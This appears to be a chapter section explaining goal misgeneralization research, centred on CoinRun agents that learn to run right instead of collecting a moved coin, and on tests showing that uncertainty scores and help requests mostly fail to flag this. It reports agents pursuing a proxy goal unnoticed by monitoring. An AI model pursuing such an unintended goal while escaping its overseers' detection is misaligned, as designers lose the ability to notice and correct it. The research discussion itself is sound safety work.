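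In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

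An agent that only runs to the right still collects some misplaced coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible, and found that the trained agents did only slightly better than this estimate. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar test, in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the misplaced coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends better.

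To separate goal misgeneralization from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path if the agent pursues some reward function $R$, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability if the agent follows some fixed rule $d$ without pursuing a goal. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward function or rule is beforehand. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

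They computed both quantities for policies in a small grid maze. When the goal moved and a policy walked to its old position, the goal-directed explanation was about eight million times as likely as the other. A policy that found the moved goal also counted as clearly goal-directed. Only a policy that had memorized one route, and got lost when its starting point changed, did not look goal-directed. So judging these policies by how purposefully they moved would not have identified the one with the wrong goal.

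### Why the moved coin is a decorrelated input

In CoinRun, the coin is the intended feature and the right end of the level is the shortcut feature. "Collect the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. Like the duck in the forest, a test level combines familiar parts in a new way. It has the same kinds of walls, monsters and coins, and the only change is that the coin is no longer always at the right end.

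The two goals also conflict only briefly. Both usually require moving right while the coin is still ahead, and they differ only when the character has to stop, jump for the coin or turn back. The coin is small, so it affects the distance between two screens even less than the bird affects the distance between two photographs.

Langosco and colleagues' agents had a second output, the *critic*, that estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, this estimate guides the *actor*, the part of the network that chooses actions. The estimate could also serve as a warning sign, since it should change when the coin appears in an unexpected place. The researchers compared the estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

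They then let the character pass through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

Three other games produced similar results:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
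|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | cheese always in the upper right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | the goal was a yellow diagonal line | a yellow gem and a red diagonal line | went to the yellow gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests, with a reward for each opened chest | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

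When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test. The kind of variety in training matters, though. In the maze, they placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner, and agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

### Requests for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could avoid pursuing the wrong goal by asking for help when it was uncertain. They trained a weak agent with the coin always at the right, and an expert agent with the coin in random places. Both learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Langosco and colleagues had also used. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with misplaced coins. Whenever it asked for help,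 the expert chose the action for that time step.

Five of the scores used the weak agent's action probabilities or logits. The agent requested help when its highest probability or logit was too low, when the probability or logit of the action it had just sampled was too low, or when the entropy was too high. To set the thresholds, Trinh and colleagues recorded each score while the weak agent played ordinary levels. For example, with a threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest probability, the agent requests help whenever it is less confident than it was in 80% of those time steps.

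On the levels with misplaced coins, a threshold at the 20th percentile led to requests in very nearly 20% of time steps, and the other percentiles matched just as closely. If the agent had been generally less confident in these levels, requests would have been more frequent. An exact match at every threshold would mean that the scores had the same distribution in both kinds of level, giving an AUROC of 0.5 for telling them apart. However, most moments in a test level are ordinary, so even a perfect detector of misplaced coins would raise the share of requests only a little.

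All five scores improved the agent's average reward compared with playing alone, even when it rarely requested help. None was significantly better than the others. But the agent rarely requested help when it met the coin, and most of its requests came at the wall at the far right, after it had passed the coin.

This timing fits the idea that a network becomes uncertain when the feature it uses takes an unusual value. In training, a level ended as soon as the character touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent had never stood there without a coin while the game continued. A coin in the middle of a level did not make the agent uncertain, because it navigated by position. In CoinRun, a late request for help can still be useful if the expert can lead the character back to the coin. Trinh and colleagues argue that waiting for a mistake largely defeats the purpose of requesting help, because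 in real uses the mistake may be serious.

### Novelty scores and random requests

Trinh and colleagues therefore also tried *Deep SVDD*, a method for detecting novel observations. It trains a network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere, then uses an observation's distance from the sphere's center to measure how unusual it is. This is much like DUQ with a single centroid for all familiar inputs. One version took the raw screen image as input, and the other took the weak agent's features from the layer before the output.

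Both versions of Deep SVDD earned more reward than the action scores at the same rate of help requests. The advantage was clear when Deep SVDD used the agent's features but slight when it used the raw image, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. Requesting help at random, with a fixed probability per time step, worked about as well as Deep SVDD and much better than the action scores.

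A rough calculation shows why. Suppose help matters only in the ten time steps around the coin. An agent that requests help at random in 20% of time steps has an 89% chance ($1-0.8^{10}$) of requesting it at least once during those ten. An agent that requests help only at the wall has almost no chance of doing so. The version of Deep SVDD that used the agent's features also spread its requests over the whole level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between the requests and the appearance of the coin, so its good results are not evidence that it detected the misplaced coin.

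When the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2024) announced the paper, it answered "mostly yes" to the question of whether requests for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization, while noting substantial weaknesses. That answer is fair for average reward, but the experiments, including the comparison with random requests, give little reason to think that the agent's uncertainty identified the moments when it needed help.

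### Do the features contain the coin?

Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels to find out how much better the requests could be. At each time step, each policy decides whether the weak agent or the expert acts. Like the oracle of Li and colleagues, these policies learn from data that a developer would not have. One received the raw screen image and the other received the weak agent's features. Both did far better than random requests, and better than the expert playing alone.

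| Input to the policy | Requests with the coin in view | Requests with no coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| Raw screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy given the raw image learned to call the expert when the coin appeared. The policy given the weak agent's features seemed to call the expert near ledges, regardless of the coin. Many coins in the test levels lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a policy that could not see the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin, and that any method that builds only on those features is fundamentally limited.

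The figures support this conclusion but do not prove it. The policy with the features may have relied on ledges because they were easy to use, even if the features contained some information about the coin. The original agent had likewise learned to go right although the coin was plainly visible. Ledges also don't fully explain the figures. If coins often lie on ledges, a policy that calls the expert near ledges should call it more often when a coin is in view, but this one called it less than half as often. Langosco and colleagues also computed which pixels most affected the critic's estimate, and their maps highlighted the end wall "at least as much as the coin", which suggests that the coin had some influence. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell from the features alone whether a coin is in view, but Trinh and colleagues do not report one.

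If they are right, this is a case of feature collapse, like the duck whose shape the network multiplied by 0. Even if the features keep a little information about the coin, a distance-based detector may miss it.

Trinh and colleagues attribute the failure to PPO discarding whatever is not immediately relevant to the reward. It is odd that this would include the coin, since the coin is the source of the reward. The agent could ignore it only because position predicted the reward equally well, and training on a few misplaced coins removes that possibility.

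### How far one small game goes

The CoinRun experiment shows that an agent can pursue the wrong goal while its uncertainty stays much the same, but not how often this happens. Trinh and colleagues studied one game and one training algorithm, with an artificial expert that took over for a single time step at a time. They did not test networks with distance-preserving layers, a Gaussian-process output or predictors trained to disagree, so their results are not direct evidence about SNGP or DDU as remedies.

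Agents have also learned wrong goals outside CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an example that nobody designed. An agent had to visit marked locations in the right order, and during training a partner sometimes showed it the order. The agent learned to follow the partner, which becomes the wrong goal when a new partner visits the locations in the worst order. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also studies levels in which the intended goal and an easier substitute require different behavior. Its agents kept enough skill in those levels to pursue the substitute, as in CoinRun. None of this work measured whether uncertainty scores would have given a warning.

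### Later tests on agents

The same group then ran a much larger test of requests for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) used 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. As before, a novice learned without an expert and could call one only in the test. The journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), keeps this restriction.

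Unlike Trinh and colleagues, they charged for help. The reward at each time step was

$$r_t=R_t-\alpha\,\bar R,$$

where $R_t$ is the ordinary reward, $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step, and the novice pays the second term only when the expert acts. Suppose an expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, so that $\bar R=0.1$, and that $\alpha=0.5$. A novice that gets the coin with 20 steps of help then scores 9. Danesh and colleagues averaged the results over a range of values for $\alpha$, because the cost of a person's time differs between uses.

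No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and random requests were again among the strongest. Scores based on logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in CoinRun. When Danesh and colleagues trained policies on the test environments to decide who should act, raw observations were a better input than the novice's features or action probabilities in 15 of the 19 environments, as they had been in CoinRun. They suggest that a network trained only to do a task alone does not learn easily usable information about its own uncertainty.

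However, the larger test does not repeat the moved-coin experiment. Its version of CoinRun trains the novice on easy levels and tests it on hard ones, so the novice fails because it lacks skill, not because it pursues the wrong goal. Uncertainty should detect this kind of failure best. In three environments, the simple scores came close to the policies trained on the test data, but no method did so on the robot tasks. One of the three was a grid puzzle in which stepping into lava is fatal, which may clearly separate safe moves from risky ones.

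Danesh and colleagues' method for choosing thresholds would also work poorly when the coin has moved. Since the developer cannot practice on the test levels, the developer simulates the test on the training levels, with an undertrained copy of the novice needing help and the novice itself acting as the expert. Methods tuned this way worked well overall and collectively came out ahead in 14 of the 19 environments. But in CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the end. The undertrained copy would fail there because it plays badly, so a threshold tuned to those failures would bring help with difficult jumps but not with misplaced coins.

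*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) instead learns how the environment changes from one time step to the next. Its method distinguishes states that the agent rarely met in training from environments whose rules have changed, and the paper reports up to 17% better detection than earlier methods. A level with a misplaced coin follows the same rules as the training levels but contains states that never occurred in them. To detect those states, a method would have to treat a coin in the middle as an important difference, which was also the difficulty for Deep SVDD.

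The most recent work tries to predict the agent's goal before deployment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in more than 100 ways and tests each in over 250 environments outside its training distribution. It then models how an agent will behave in such environments using only a description of its training, and reports a good fit to the observed behavior. A developer could use such a model even if the agent showed no uncertainty at the coin, but would first have to think of testing a moved coin.
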